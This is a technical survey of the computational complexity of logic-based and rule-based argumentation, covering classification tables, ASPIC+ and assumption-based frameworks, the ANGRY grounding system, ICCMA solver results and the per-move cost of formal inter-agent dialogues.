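Creignou and colleagues classify the complexity of three problems for every constraint language. The problems are to decide whether the knowledge base contains a support for a claim (existence), whether a given set of formulas and a claim form an argument (verification), and whether some argument for the claim uses a particular formula (relevance).

| Constraint language | Existence | Verification | Relevance |
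|---|---|---|---|
| Only clauses without negation, or only clauses of negated letters | P | P | P |
| Other Schaefer languages that are trivially satisfiable | P | P | NP-complete |
| Schaefer, not trivially satisfiable | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Trivially satisfiable, not Schaefer | coNP-complete | DP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Neither | Σ2p-complete | DP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

The rain example, with p, p→q and ¬q, belongs in the third row. All three formulas are Horn clauses, but p rules out making every letter false and ¬q rules out making every letter true. An agent can check an argument it receives in such a language in polynomial time, but finding its own argument may be NP-complete.

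To see why the search stays hard, suppose a team needs exactly one driver and exactly one first-aider. Ann, Ben and Cal can drive, and Ben, Cal and Dee know first aid. For each skill, the knowledge base has one formula per candidate, such as "driving is covered, Ann is on the team, and Ben and Cal are not". Ann's driving formula and Dee's first-aid formula together support the claim that both skills are covered. But Ann's driving formula and Ben's first-aid formula contradict each other, because the first says Ben is not on the team and the second says he is.

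Checking one selection only requires looking for someone who is both on the team and off it, but 40 skills with three candidates each give about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ selections. Creignou and colleagues use formulas of essentially this form to prove that existence is NP-complete. Each formula is a list of literals joined by "and", which fits all four Schaefer types, so restricting formulas to any of these types does not remove the search through selections.

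In the fourth row of the table, deciding whether an argument exists may be easier than verifying one, because a support must be minimal. The agent can establish that a support exists by testing the whole knowledge base, but to verify a particular support it must also show that no premise is superfluous. The proof of DP-hardness takes an instance of Critical-Sat, adds a new letter u to every clause, and makes u the claim. The earlier list p, ¬p∨q, ¬q becomes the support {p∨u, ¬p∨q∨u, ¬q∨u}. These premises are consistent because they are all true when u is true. When u is false, they reduce to the original contradictory list, so they entail u. Each premise is needed because removing any clause from the original list makes it consistent.

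Relevance is the hardest of the three problems, again because of minimality. A formula is relevant only if an argument needs it, so adding it to a support that already works is not enough. The problem is NP-complete even when the only constraint allowed is that two letters have the same value. In the proof, the claim is c₀ = s, and the formula tested for relevance is the last link of a chain c₀ = c₁ = … = cₖ = s. The other links stand for the clauses of a satisfiability problem. For each letter x in that problem, one premise represents making x true and another represents making it false, and each contains the links for the clauses that its choice satisfies. Using both premises for the same letter also gives c₀ = x = s, which proves the claim without the last link. A support that needs the last link must therefore correspond to a consistent choice of values.

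Relevance is easy to check if no formula contains a negated letter, because such premises do not combine to produce new clauses. Together they entail a clause without negation only if one of them entails it by itself, so the agent can examine premises one at a time. But just replacing the constraint x∨y with (x∨y) ∧ (y = z) makes relevance NP-complete.

The opposite question is whether some argument for the claim avoids a particular formula. An agent can answer it by deleting the formula and searching the remaining formulas for an argument. The question is therefore as hard as deciding whether any argument for the claim exists, as Creignou, Schmidt and colleagues show in *Sets of Boolean Connectives that make Argumentation Easier*.

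### What agents can no longer say

Suppose an argument relies on the premises that the north gate was not open (¬n) and that the south gate was not open (¬s). Another agent knows that a visitor got in, so at least one gate was open, but it doesn't know which. Its counterargument needs the claim n∨s, which is not equivalent to any set of Horn clauses.

Creignou and colleagues give a test that confirms this. If two assignments satisfy a set of Horn clauses, then so must a third that makes true exactly the letters true in both. An assignment that makes only n true satisfies n∨s, and so does one that makes only s true. They have no true letter in common, so the third assignment makes both letters false and violates n∨s. Adding auxiliary letters does not help, because the test still applies to the values of n and s.

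Choosing different letters sometimes makes the checks easier by turning a statement into a Horn clause. If the letters mean "the north gate was shut" and "the south gate was shut", the counterclaim that they are not both true is a Horn clause. But no such choice works for the statement that exactly one of three suspects is guilty. "At least one is guilty" is a Horn clause only if at least two of the letters mean "innocent". For those two suspects, "they are not both guilty" then becomes "at least one of them is innocent", which is not a Horn clause because it has two letters that are not negated.

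The other restrictions exclude statements that are just as ordinary:

- Dual Horn clauses cannot express that a patient must not take two particular drugs together, because ¬a∨¬b has two negated letters.
- Two-literal clauses cannot express a rule with two joint conditions, such as "if the patient has a fever and a rash, test for measles".
- Linear equations cannot express "if it rained, the road is wet". A consistent set of linear equations always has a power of two as its number of satisfying assignments, and p→q has three.

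A more serious drawback of trivially satisfiable languages is that no argument has a counterargument, because every formula the agents can state is true under the same assignment. If the agents are to disagree, this rules out three of the five rows in the results table, including every row where existence is in P or coNP-complete. The best remaining combination is polynomial verification with an NP-complete search.

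### Restricting the connectives

Agents can also restrict which connectives they use and nest them as deeply as they like. Emil Post described all the possible sets of connectives in 1941, and *Complexity of logic-based argumentation in Post's framework* determines how hard the argumentation problems are for nearly all of them. The main boundaries are these:

| Permitted connectives | Existence | Verification | Relevance |
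|---|---|---|---|
| Only "and", only "or", or only "not" | P | P | P |
| Only "if and only if" | P | P | in NP |
| Only exclusive "or" | in NP | P | in NP |
| "And" with "or", or "if … then" alone | coNP-complete | DP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| "x and not y" alone, or all connectives | Σ2p-complete | DP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

The entries "in NP" are upper bounds, and the 2011 paper left open whether those problems also have polynomial methods.

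Removing negation makes existence easier because formulas built from "and", "or" and "if … then" are all true when every letter is true. Verification stays DP-complete, however, even if "if … then" is the only connective. Horn clauses also express conditional rules and are easy to check, but they don't allow conditionals to be nested. Nested conditionals can express the alternatives that Horn clauses exclude, since (a→b)→b is equivalent to a∨b. To make checking easy, the agents have to restrict where a connective may appear as well as which ones they use.

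The fragments in the first row of the table are too weak for most uses, and according to the paper, its tractable fragments are "of little practical relevance". A knowledge base that uses only "and" or only "or" cannot be inconsistent. If it uses only "not", every formula is equivalent to a single literal, so an argument can only restate its premise.

### Which quantities have to be small?

A problem may also be manageable because some part of the input is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable if a program can solve it in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where n is the length of the input and k is the quantity expected to be small. The function f may grow very quickly, but the exponent c must not depend on k. *Parameterized Complexity of Logic-Based Argumentation in Schaefer's Framework* tests three choices of k: the sizes of the claim, the knowledge base and the support.

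A short claim often does not make the checks easier. In the team example, the claim lists every skill, so it grows with the problem. But the link c₁ = c₂ could replace "driving is covered" in the formulas, and c₂ = c₃ could replace "first aid is covered". The claim for these two skills is then c₁ = c₃, and for 40 skills it is c₁ = c₄₁, which still has only two letters. The search is just as hard, so existence remains NP-hard for claims of a fixed size in most Schaefer languages that allow disagreement. In languages that are not Schaefer, a short claim does not lower the complexity of existence or verification either.

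A small claim limits the search if every premise is a list of literals joined by "and". One premise is enough for each literal in the claim, so a claim with three literals needs at most three premises. With 1,000 premises in the knowledge base, the agent has fewer than 170 million sets to try, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. A similar limit applies if the premises can also contain short clauses without negation. These methods are still not fixed-parameter tractable, because each additional literal in the claim raises the exponent on the number of premises. The paper places the two cases in the classes W[1] and W[2], which include problems that researchers believe have no fixed-parameter method, but it does not prove that these cases are among the hardest in those classes.

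In any Schaefer language, existence and relevance are both fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the size of the knowledge base. A knowledge base of twenty formulas has about a million subsets, and the agent can check each one quickly. Limiting the size of the support doesn't help as much in these languages, because verification already takes only polynomial time.

In other languages, having few formulas does little to make the checks easier, because one formula can be a conjunction of thousands of clauses. Let φ be such a conjunction and t a letter that does not occur in it. A knowledge base that contains only φ∧t has a support for t exactly when φ is satisfiable, so even with a single premise the agent may have to solve an NP-complete problem. The paper gives a coNP-type upper bound for small knowledge bases in these languages, but its proof assumes that the number of formulas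 limits their total length, which fails here. If "small" refers to the number of formulas, the bound would imply that NP equals coNP. In such a language, the total length of the premises or the number of letters in them has to be small.

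## Are rule-based argumentation frameworks easier to check?

Assumption-based argumentation and the most common version of ASPIC+ build arguments from explicitly listed if-then rules. The rules connect atoms, which are statements without internal logical structure. "It rained" and "it did not rain" are two different atoms, and they conflict only because the knowledge base declares one to be the contrary of the other. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) notes that this version of ASPIC+ is also called the Horn variant. An agent can check an argument made of Horn clauses in polynomial time, and can do the same for an argument made of these rules if they contain no variables.

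### Deriving a claim by forward chaining

Take four rules about a road in winter:

- rain → wet
- wet, frost → ice
- ice → closed
- dry → no rain

The assumptions are "rain", "frost" and "dry". Their contraries are, in order, "no rain", "thaw" and "wet". No rule concludes "thaw".

Suppose an agent receives the argument that the road is closed, with the support {rain, frost}. It can check the argument by forward chaining, starting with the support and repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions it already has until nothing new appears. The first round adds "wet", the second "ice" and the third "closed", and the fourth adds nothing. The results include "closed", so the claim follows from the support. The nearest equivalent here to a consistency check is whether the support attacks itself. It does not, because the results include neither "no rain" nor "thaw". To test minimality, the agent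 leaves out one assumption at a time. "Frost" alone leads to nothing new and "rain" alone leads only to "wet", so the argument needs both.

Every round except the last adds at least one atom, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of atoms. With 1,000 atoms and 10,000 rules, even a program that rereads every rule in each round makes at most about ten million rule checks.

Forward chaining is fast partly because it tracks conclusions rather than arguments. If a claim depends on a chain of 40 conclusions and two rules lead to each of them, there are over a trillion arguments for the claim, but the agent has only 80 rules to apply.

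### When the rules encode classical logic

ASPIC+ users can have the strict rules encode classical logic instead of listing them, and then a single step can be as hard to check as any classical entailment. Suppose the agent knows that the road is wet or icy, that a wet road is closed and that an icy road is closed. Classical logic entails that the road is closed, but forward chaining cannot derive this, because neither "wet" nor "icy" is available on its own to trigger a rule. The agent has to consider the two cases separately.

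Assumption-based argumentation has the same problem when its underlying logic is classical, as in default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default rule might let an agent conclude that Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird and nothing shows that Tweety is a penguin or cannot fly. The agent may use any classical entailment between applications of such rules. *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics* (Dunne, 2008) reports that checking whether a claim can be derived takes polynomial time for logic programs, which list their rules, and is coNP-complete for default logic.

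### Deciding which assumptions to accept

An agent that has checked the argument about the closed road still has to decide whether to accept it, because the assumption "dry" leads to "no rain", which attacks the argument's support.

A set of assumptions is admissible if it does not attack itself and it attacks every set that attacks it. There may be exponentially many attacking sets, but Dvořák and Dunne describe a test that does not check each one. The agent removes every assumption that the set attacks and runs forward chaining on all the others together. If together they do not attack the set, no subset of them does, because adding assumptions never cancels a derivation.

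The set {rain, frost} derives "wet", which attacks "dry". Without "dry", only "rain" and "frost" remain, and they derive neither "no rain" nor "thaw", so the set is admissible. The set {dry, frost} is also admissible, because it derives "no rain" and so attacks "rain". These two sets are the preferred extensions.

The same test gives the grounded extension. The agent starts with the empty set, which attacks nothing, so all three assumptions remain. Together they derive "wet" and "no rain", but not "thaw", so only "frost" is safe. Adding it changes nothing further, so the grounded extension is {frost}, and a cautious agent does not conclude that the road is closed. As in the earlier rain example, an undisputed camera reading that the road is wet would settle the conflict, and the agent would accept that the road is closed.

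All of these steps take polynomial time, so an agent that uses listed rules and grounded semantics can check an argument and decide whether to accept it within a predictable time.

A bolder agent may accept a claim if at least one preferred extension supports it, but finding one can require a search even when every rule is a Horn clause. Any list of clauses can be turned into such a question. For each letter x, the agents create the assumptions "x is true" and "x is false", each the contrary of the other. For each clause, they add rules that derive it from each assumption that satisfies it, and a final rule derives "solved" from all the clauses together. Forward chaining from all the assumptions derives "solved" even when the clauses are unsatisfiable, because it can use assumptions that contradict each other. An admissible set contains at most one assumption per letter, so some admissible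 set derives "solved" exactly when the clauses are satisfiable. The problem is therefore NP-hard, and because a proposed set can be checked quickly, it is NP-complete.

Deciding whether a claim follows from every preferred extension is harder still (Π2p-complete). A single preferred extension that lacks the claim is a counterexample, but confirming that it is preferred requires showing that no larger set containing it is admissible, which is itself a coNP problem. For stable extensions, the same decision is only coNP-complete, because a stable extension attacks every assumption outside it, and an agent can confirm this with one run of forward chaining.

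Ideal semantics is a compromise between grounded and preferred semantics. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set that is contained in every preferred extension. Dunne proves that, under standard conjectures, it is easier to find than the claims that follow from every preferred extension. With listed rules, the agent first asks, for each assumption, whether some admissible set contains it. These are NP questions, and none depends on the answer to another, so the agent can ask them all at once. It can then use the answers to compute the ideal extension in polynomial time by repeatedly discarding assumptions that it cannot defend. Dunne also gives strong evidence that no method needs essentially less computation.

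When the underlying logic is classical, each run of forward chaining becomes a set of entailment checks. Dimopoulos, Nebel and Toni proved that in default logic this moves the problems for preferred and stable extensions up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Dvořák and Dunne summarise their work. The hardness proof for default logic resembles the one for finding a support in classical logic, except that it uses a pair of default rules for each letter instead of a pair of contradictory premises.

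### Assumptions that rules can conclude

The test for admissibility works only if the framework is flat, meaning that no set of assumptions derives an assumption outside the set. In practice, this means no rule concludes an assumption. The road example is flat, but a framework built from several agents' pooled knowledge may not be, because one agent may have a rule that concludes what another assumes. Lehtonen, Rapberger and colleagues (2024), in *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation*, mention merged knowledge bases as one reason to study frameworks that need not be flat.

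In a non-flat framework, an acceptable set must be closed, meaning that it contains every assumption it derives, and only closed sets count as attackers. Suppose the assumptions are that the north bridge, the south bridge and the ring road are open, and a rule says that the ring road is open if both bridges are. An agent defends a set that proves the ring road is shut. An opponent who assumes that both bridges are open must also assume that the ring road is open, which the agent can refute. An opponent who assumes only that the north bridge is open avoids this problem. The agent therefore cannot just test all the remaining assumptions together, as it could in a flat framework. It has to look for smaller sets that attack its own set without deriving anything it can refute.

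This search raises the complexity even if deriving a claim is still easy. With listed rules, deciding whether some complete extension supports a claim goes from NP-complete to Σ2p-complete. The increase is larger for grounded semantics. A non-flat framework may have no complete extension, and deciding whether a claim follows from the grounded extension is DP2-complete, which combines a Σ2p question with a Π2p question. An agent that chose grounded semantics for its predictable running time therefore loses that guarantee.

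Lehtonen and colleagues cite Dimopoulos, Nebel and Toni (2002) and Čyras, Heinrich and Toni (2021) for the rise in complexity, and say that all major reasoning tasks move up one level. But in their own list, the problem for stable extensions remains NP-complete. To verify a stable extension, an agent only has to check that the set is closed and attacks everything outside it, without searching through the attackers.

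Translating the framework into a graph does not remove the difficulty. Lehtonen and colleagues prove that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no translation into a graph of polynomial size lets an agent decide in polynomial time whether a set of assumptions is admissible or complete, however long the translation takes. Their program leaves out redundant arguments, such as those for which a smaller support would do, and reasons on the resulting graph of attacks and supports. On many test instances, it was still faster than a program that worked directly on the rules. For flat frameworks, though, direct methods are usually faster.

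### ASPIC+ with and without preferences

Flat assumption-based argumentation is a special case of ASPIC+ in which every rule is strict, so ASPIC+ without preferences is at least as hard to check. A short translation in the other direction shows that it is no harder. The defeasible rule "rain ⇒ wet" becomes the strict rule "rain, rule applies → wet", where "rule applies" is a new assumption. Anything that attacks the conclusion "wet", such as a report of a dry road, or the step itself, such as the tarpaulin over the road, becomes a reason against this assumption. Ordinary premises also become assumptions, with a new atom standing in for any premise that is also the conclusion of a rule. The result is a flat framework of about the same size, with the same attacks.

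Preferences complicate this translation because whether an attack succeeds can depend on how the attacking argument reached its conclusion. Suppose one rule derives "dry" from a road sensor and another derives it from a neighbour's remark. The argument from the sensor may outweigh the argument that the road is wet, while the argument from the remark does not. Forward chaining shows that "dry" can be derived, but the agent also has to know which of possibly trillions of derivations are strong enough.

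The difficulty depends on how the framework compares arguments. If all the rules are defeasible and arguments are compared only by their last rule, the agent can determine in advance which rules can defeat which others, and the translation still works. If whole arguments are compared, or if strict steps follow the defeasible ones, a conclusion no longer has a single strength. Preferences cannot lower the worst-case complexity, because a user may leave the preference order empty.

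The table covers both frameworks. "Some" means that a claim must follow from at least one extension, and "every" means that it must follow from all of them. Σ3p, Π3p and Π4p are complexity classes at the third and fourth levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Autoepistemic logic is a non-flat system for reasoning about an agent's own beliefs.

| Framework | Derive a claim | Some preferred | Every preferred | Some stable | Every stable |
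|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assumption-based, listed rules | P | NP-complete | Π2p-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| ASPIC+, listed rules, no preferences | P | NP-complete | Π2p-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| ASPIC+, listed rules, preferences | P | NP-hard | Π2p-hard | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Non-flat assumption-based, listed rules | P | Σ2p-complete | in Π3p | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
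| Flat assumption-based, default logic | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete | Π3p-complete | Σ2p-complete | Π2p-complete |
| Non-flat assumption-based, autoepistemic logic | coNP-complete | Σ3p-complete | Π4p-complete | Σ2p-complete | Π2p-complete |

### Rules with variables

People who write rules usually want variables, so that one rule, such as "if X is flooded, X is closed", can cover every road. Most programs for rule-based argumentation accept only rules without variables, so a step called grounding first replaces the variables with constants. The problem remains decidable, unlike first-order entailment, because there are only finitely many constants to insert.

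The simplest method replaces a rule's variables with constants in every possible way. With c constants, a rule with v variables has cᵛ instances. With 300 constants, a rule with three variables has 27 million instances and a rule with five has about 2.4 trillion. The number of instances grows polynomially with c if v is fixed, but exponentially with v.

Most of these instances can never be part of an argument. Diller and colleagues give the example of a rule f(X,Y) → b(X), the constants 1 and 2, and the single fact f(1,2). The simple method produces four instances, but only f(1,2) → b(1) can be used in an argument. Their program, ANGRY, finds the usable instances by translating the rules into Datalog, a language for querying databases. A Datalog engine computes by forward chaining which conditions can be met, and ANGRY keeps only the corresponding instances.

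ANGRY then shrinks the result in two more ways. It can drop any assumption or defeasible step that undisputed facts and strict rules already defeat, since no extension would include it. It also turns whatever follows from facts by strict rules alone into a fact. Diller and colleagues prove that the acceptable conclusions stay the same under complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics. The method does not yet handle preferences.

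ANGRY's developers tested it on 20 instances modelled on legal rules. The task was to list all the sets of conclusions under complete semantics, with limits of 20 minutes for grounding, 20 minutes for reasoning and 32 gigabytes of memory. ANGRY combined with an existing solver completed 16 instances. Arg2P, the only earlier system the developers knew of that accepts a similar language with variables, completed six.

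A larger test used random rules over roughly 300 constants, with 43,200 to 655,584 facts. The table gives the number of instances solved out of 20.

| Rules | Up to 3 variables per rule | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| 20 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| 40 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| 80 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 160 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

With up to 13 variables per rule, the program solved four of the ten-rule instances and none of those with 20 or 40 rules. Grounding was nearly always the obstacle. Across the whole test, the solver completed 235 of the 253 instances that ANGRY finished grounding. Diller and colleagues expect most real applications to need no more than four or five variables per rule. That may well be right for rules people write for their own use, but their experiments do not test this assumption.

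### How solvers perform

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) compares solvers on a common set of problems. Its 2025 edition, described in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, 2025), had a track for flat assumption-based argumentation with listed rules and no variables. Solvers had 1,200 seconds of processor time and 32 gigabytes of memory for each of 320 frameworks. Of these, 80 came from the previous edition's random generator, 120 from a generator designed to produce hard cases, and 120 from one inspired by a real application.

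*Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) describes a set of 400 ICCMA frameworks with between 25 and 5,000 atoms, of which 10% or 30% are assumptions. The largest frameworks therefore have at least 500 assumptions, which can form at least 2⁵⁰⁰ different sets.

ASPforABA, by Tuomo Lehtonen and Matti Järvisalo, won all six tasks. The competition scores a solver by its average time and counts each failure as 2,400 seconds, so dividing the score by 2,400 gives an upper limit on the share of failures. ASPforABA's worst score was 344 seconds, for deciding whether a claim follows from every preferred extension, so it solved at least 85% of those problems even though the task is Π2p-complete. Its best score was 162 seconds, for finding a stable extension, so it solved at least 93% of those.

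These shares are high partly because the 120 frameworks inspired by a real application were easy for the competition's tasks. On its worst task, ASPforABA may have failed on up to 23% of the other 200 frameworks, if all its failures were among them.

The choice of solver also matters a great deal. In deciding whether some stable extension supports a claim, the winner, ASPforABA, solved at least 89% of the problems. The scores in ICCMA's *Results and Data* (2025) imply that MS-DIS, another entrant, solved fewer than 3% of them. But Apostolakis and colleagues report that other solvers completed some frameworks on which ASPforABA failed.

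## What does each move in a dialogue cost the agents?

A solver in a competition works on one problem until it finishes or runs out of time, whereas an agent in a dialogue faces such a problem before almost every move, and what the other agent says can change the next one. *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) describes a system in which two agents exchange arguments in propositional logic, and Parsons and colleagues extended it in 2003. The system specifies what an agent must establish before each move, so we can count the checks.

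### Knowledge bases, commitment stores and moves

Each agent has a private knowledge base, which may be inconsistent. Parsons and Sklar point out in *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue* that in this kind of model, the private beliefs usually stay fixed during the dialogue. Each agent also has a commitment store, a public record of what it has asserted or accepted, which starts empty and changes as the dialogue proceeds. An agent builds its arguments from its own knowledge base and the other agent's commitment store.

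| Move | Purpose | Added to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| question(p) | ask whether p is true | nothing |
| assert(p) | state p | p |
| challenge(p) | ask for the support for p | nothing |
| assert(S) | give the support S | every formula in S |
| accept(p) or accept(S) | agree | p, or every formula in S |

No move takes anything back out of a store.

The agents also rank their formulas in layers, with the most firmly believed in layer 1, and they agree on the ranking. An argument is only as strong as its least firmly believed premise, so one that needs a formula from layer 2 is weaker than one that uses only layer 1. An argument can attack only the premises of another, and the attack fails if the attacked argument is strictly stronger. An argument is acceptable to an agent if it belongs to the grounded extension of the graph formed by the successful attacks.

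### What each attitude requires

An attitude is a rule for when an agent may assert or accept a formula. The 2002 paper has two attitudes for asserting (confident and thoughtful) and three for accepting (credulous, cautious and skeptical). The 2003 paper adds "careful" for asserting, so the attitudes form three pairs.

| Asserting | Accepting | What the agent needs | Hardest part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
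| confident | credulous | an argument for p | finding a support for p (Σ2p-complete) |
| careful | cautious | an argument for p, and no stronger one for ¬p | also ruling out a stronger argument for ¬p (Π2p-complete) |
| thoughtful | skeptical | an acceptable argument for p | also ruling out attackers (Π2p-complete), or defeating them (no exact class given) |

The 2002 definition of a cautious agent was looser. It required only that the agent have no stronger argument for ¬p, so the agent could accept p without any argument for it.

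Parsons and colleagues proved the classes in the first and third rows. The class in the second row follows from the one in the first, because a stronger argument for ¬p can use only the layers above the weakest premise of the argument for p. The agent can delete the other layers and search the rest for a support for ¬p.

Parsons and colleagues say that acceptability is harder to establish than the other two conditions. Much of the extra difficulty comes from the layers. If all formulas are in one layer, any argument that attacks a premise has an attacker of its own. The premise and the attacker's support are jointly inconsistent, so they contain a minimal inconsistent set. That set includes at least one of the attacker's premises, and the rest of the set entails that premise's negation. An argument without attackers therefore attacks nothing, so it cannot defend another argument. The grounded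 extension then contains only the unattacked arguments, and a skeptical agent can assess an argument with one search per premise. With several layers, a strong argument may defeat an attacker and survive the reply, so the agent may also have to look for attackers of attackers.

If the speaker supplies the support, a credulous listener only has to verify the argument instead of searching for a support. Verification is DP-complete. A skeptical listener saves less work, because it still has to search its own beliefs for attackers, which the speaker cannot do for it.

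### An information-seeking dialogue step by step

In an information-seeking dialogue, one agent asks a question and the other answers. The questioner accepts the answer if its attitude allows, and otherwise challenges it. The questioner then considers each premise of the support in the same way before returning to the answer.

Suppose a route planner asks a weather station whether the road is wet. The station is thoughtful and knows that it rained (p) and that rain makes the road wet (p→q). The planner is skeptical and knows that the air pressure was high overnight (h). It also has a rule of thumb that high pressure means no rain (h→¬p), which is in layer 2. The other three formulas are in layer 1. In the table, a "search" looks through sets of premises, and a "test" is a single consistency or entailment check.

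| Step | Agent | Move | Checks before the move | Added to its store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | planner | question(q) | none | nothing |
| 2 | station | assert(q) | find a consistent support that entails q (1 search); look for attackers of p and of p→q (2 searches) | q |
| 3 | planner | challenge(q) | look for its own support for q (1 search) | nothing |
| 4 | station | assert({p, p→q}) | none, if it kept the results of step 2 | p, p→q |
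| 5 | planner | accept(p) | p is consistent (1 test); no attacker of p is strong enough (1 search) | p |
| 6 | planner | accept(p→q) | p→q is consistent (1 test); no attacker of p→q is strong enough (1 search) | p→q |
| 7 | planner | accept(q) | the support is consistent, entails q and is minimal (4 tests) | q |

A challenge has no condition of its own, but the protocol lets the planner challenge only what it cannot accept. At step 3, the planner must therefore first establish that it has no acceptable argument for q. The table and the papers' proofs both assume that a bare answer does not count as an argument, although the definitions, read literally, would let the planner take q from the station's store and use it as an argument for q.

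At step 5 the planner has an argument against p, since h and h→¬p entail ¬p. This argument depends on a layer 2 formula, so it is weaker than p and the attack fails. At step 7 the planner can reuse the searches from steps 5 and 6, because both premises of the station's argument are in layer 1.

If p→q were in layer 2, that shortcut would fail. The station's argument as a whole would be no stronger than the planner's argument against p, so the attack would succeed. The planner would then have to look for something that defeats the attacker. It would find that h and p, both in layer 1, contradict the rule of thumb, so it could still accept q.

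These seven moves take six searches, three by each agent, and the planner also runs six tests. If the support has n premises, all in layer 1, a dialogue that follows the same pattern takes n + 5 moves and 2n + 2 searches, so a support with 40 premises takes 45 moves and 82 searches. *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge) describes a longer form in which the questioner challenges every premise. The other agent can usually answer such a challenge only by repeating the premise, and the dialogue then takes 3n + 6 moves.

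Most of the searches in the example are easy. The layer 1 formulas available to the planner are all true when h, p and q are true, so this one assignment shows that no attacker is strong enough. An agent loses this shortcut once the formulas it must search contain a conflict, which is common in a knowledge base that may be inconsistent. Restricting the agents to Horn clauses would turn each search into an NP problem but would not reduce the number of searches.

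### Why termination results do not limit the time per move

Parsons and colleagues prove that all their dialogues end. The knowledge bases are finite, so there are finitely many moves, and a dialogue stops if an agent repeats one. Their 2003 paper also shows that the number of moves in an information-seeking dialogue grows at most in proportion to the size of the answering agent's knowledge base. In an inquiry dialogue, where the agents look for a proof together, the number grows at most in proportion to the combined size of both knowledge bases.

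These results count each move as one step, however much computation an agent does before making it. The dialogue about the road would still have seven moves if the station's support involved 60 letters and took decades to check by brute force. In first-order logic, a single check might never finish, so the dialogue could stall without exceeding the limit on moves.

Later systems have similar guarantees. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), one agent explains a conclusion to another whose knowledge differs. Every such dialogue terminates, and the proof again relies on finite knowledge bases and a ban on repeated moves. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) represents the attacks and replies in a dialogue as a tree. The tree can be infinite even when the proponent always has a reply, so the paper counts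 an argument as accepted under grounded semantics only if the tree is finite. Even a finite tree can be too large for an agent to build in the time it has.

Some systems limit the length of the dialogue. In *Applications of Argumentation-based Dialogues*, Xydis, Castagna and colleagues (2025) describe a persuasion system by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe that stops after a fixed number of turns. Their review lists the usual components of a dialogue system as moves, a dialogue history, a protocol and sometimes a strategy, but it doesn't include a limit on the computation used for each move.

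### How growing commitment stores add to the work

Each new formula that an agent asserts can double the number of subsets the listener may have to search, so 20 assertions can multiply that number by about a million. The listener cannot choose which formulas the agent asserts.

New formulas can also overturn earlier results. Whether a support is consistent, entails its claim and is minimal depends only on the support and the claim, so the planner never has to repeat those tests. But acceptability depends on everything the planner can use. Suppose it also knows that the maintenance crew washes the rain gauge only on dry nights (w→¬p), and that this formula is in layer 1. On its own, the formula gives the planner no argument against p. Later the planner asks about something else, and the station mentions that the crew washed the gauge last night (w), also in layer 1. The planner now has an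 argument against p that is as strong as p, so it can no longer regard p as acceptable. But p and q are already in its store, and there is no move to retract them.

Parsons and colleagues describe this kind of case in their work on classes of protocols. One agent makes a remark that seems unrelated to anything the two have agreed, but it completes an argument against something they agreed, which only the other agent can build. To guard against this, an agent would have to search again, after each new assertion, for attackers of everything it had accepted. The protocols require an agent to check only when it accepts a claim.

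The order of assertions can also affect the outcome. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) gives an example in which the first agent has two arguments for c, one through b and one through f. The second agent believes b and also believes that b and f cannot both be true. If the first agent starts with the argument through b, the second accepts c. If it starts with the argument through f, that argument's premises let the second agent attack both arguments, and c fails.

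Agents can remove the effect of order by asserting everything they know, but Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that this would be inefficient in communication, time and computation. They would prefer agents to assert only the formulas that bear on the question, but they had no systematic way to identify these in advance. Until there is one, an agent that wants an outcome independent of tactics has to put everything it knows into the stores, which makes every later search larger.

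### When an agent cannot carry out its attitude

The definitions of the attitudes specify what must be true before an agent may speak, but not what the agent should do if it runs out of time before finding out. We can still infer from them what happens to an agent with a time limit.

The skeptical planner's timeout rule determines which mistake it makes when it cannot finish checking an argument. If it stops looking for attackers of p and accepts p because it has found none so far, it has done only what a credulous agent does. If it also stopped before verifying the support, it has done less, because a credulous agent at least needs an argument. If it instead refuses whatever it cannot finish checking, it will turn down arguments that a skeptical agent should accept.

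The same applies to asserting. A thoughtful station that gives up searching for attackers behaves like a confident one. Parsons and colleagues suggested in 2002 that the confident attitude suits agents with limited resources, since they can assert what seems reasonable and look for further backing only if another agent objects. But a confident agent still has to search for a consistent support.

If the station also skips the consistency check, it becomes what the papers call a thoughtless agent, which asserts anything that follows from its knowledge base. Parsons and colleagues leave this attitude out of their classification because a thoughtless agent can assert exactly the same non-trivial formulas as a confident one. A formula is non-trivial if it follows from some consistent set of premises. An agent with unlimited computation can tell which formulas those are, but for other agents the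 difference between the two attitudes matters a great deal, because a thoughtless agent with an inconsistent knowledge base could assert any formula.

The other agent may have no way to notice any of this. If the station were merely confident and the planner merely credulous, the dialogue about the road would consist of the same seven moves and leave the same formulas in the stores. An agent learns little more from a refusal. The station can reply to a question with U if it cannot answer "for whatever reason", whether it doesn't know or its search ran out of time, and the planner is not allowed to challenge U. When the planner cannot accept a premise, it can only challenge that premise, and the dialogue ends when it has to repeat the challenge. The planner never states its objection, so the station cannot tell whether the planner has a strong counterargument or just didn't finish checking.

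The attitudes are hard to monitor because they refer to private knowledge bases. According to Xydis and colleagues, some researchers think a protocol should only keep a dialogue coherent, whereas Parsons and colleagues want the protocol to refer to private beliefs so that agents are rational and honest. A rule about the public record is easier to enforce, since anyone can check whether an agent has contradicted its own store. But even this check can require a hard consistency test, and it would not show whether the agent had looked for attackers in its own knowledge base.

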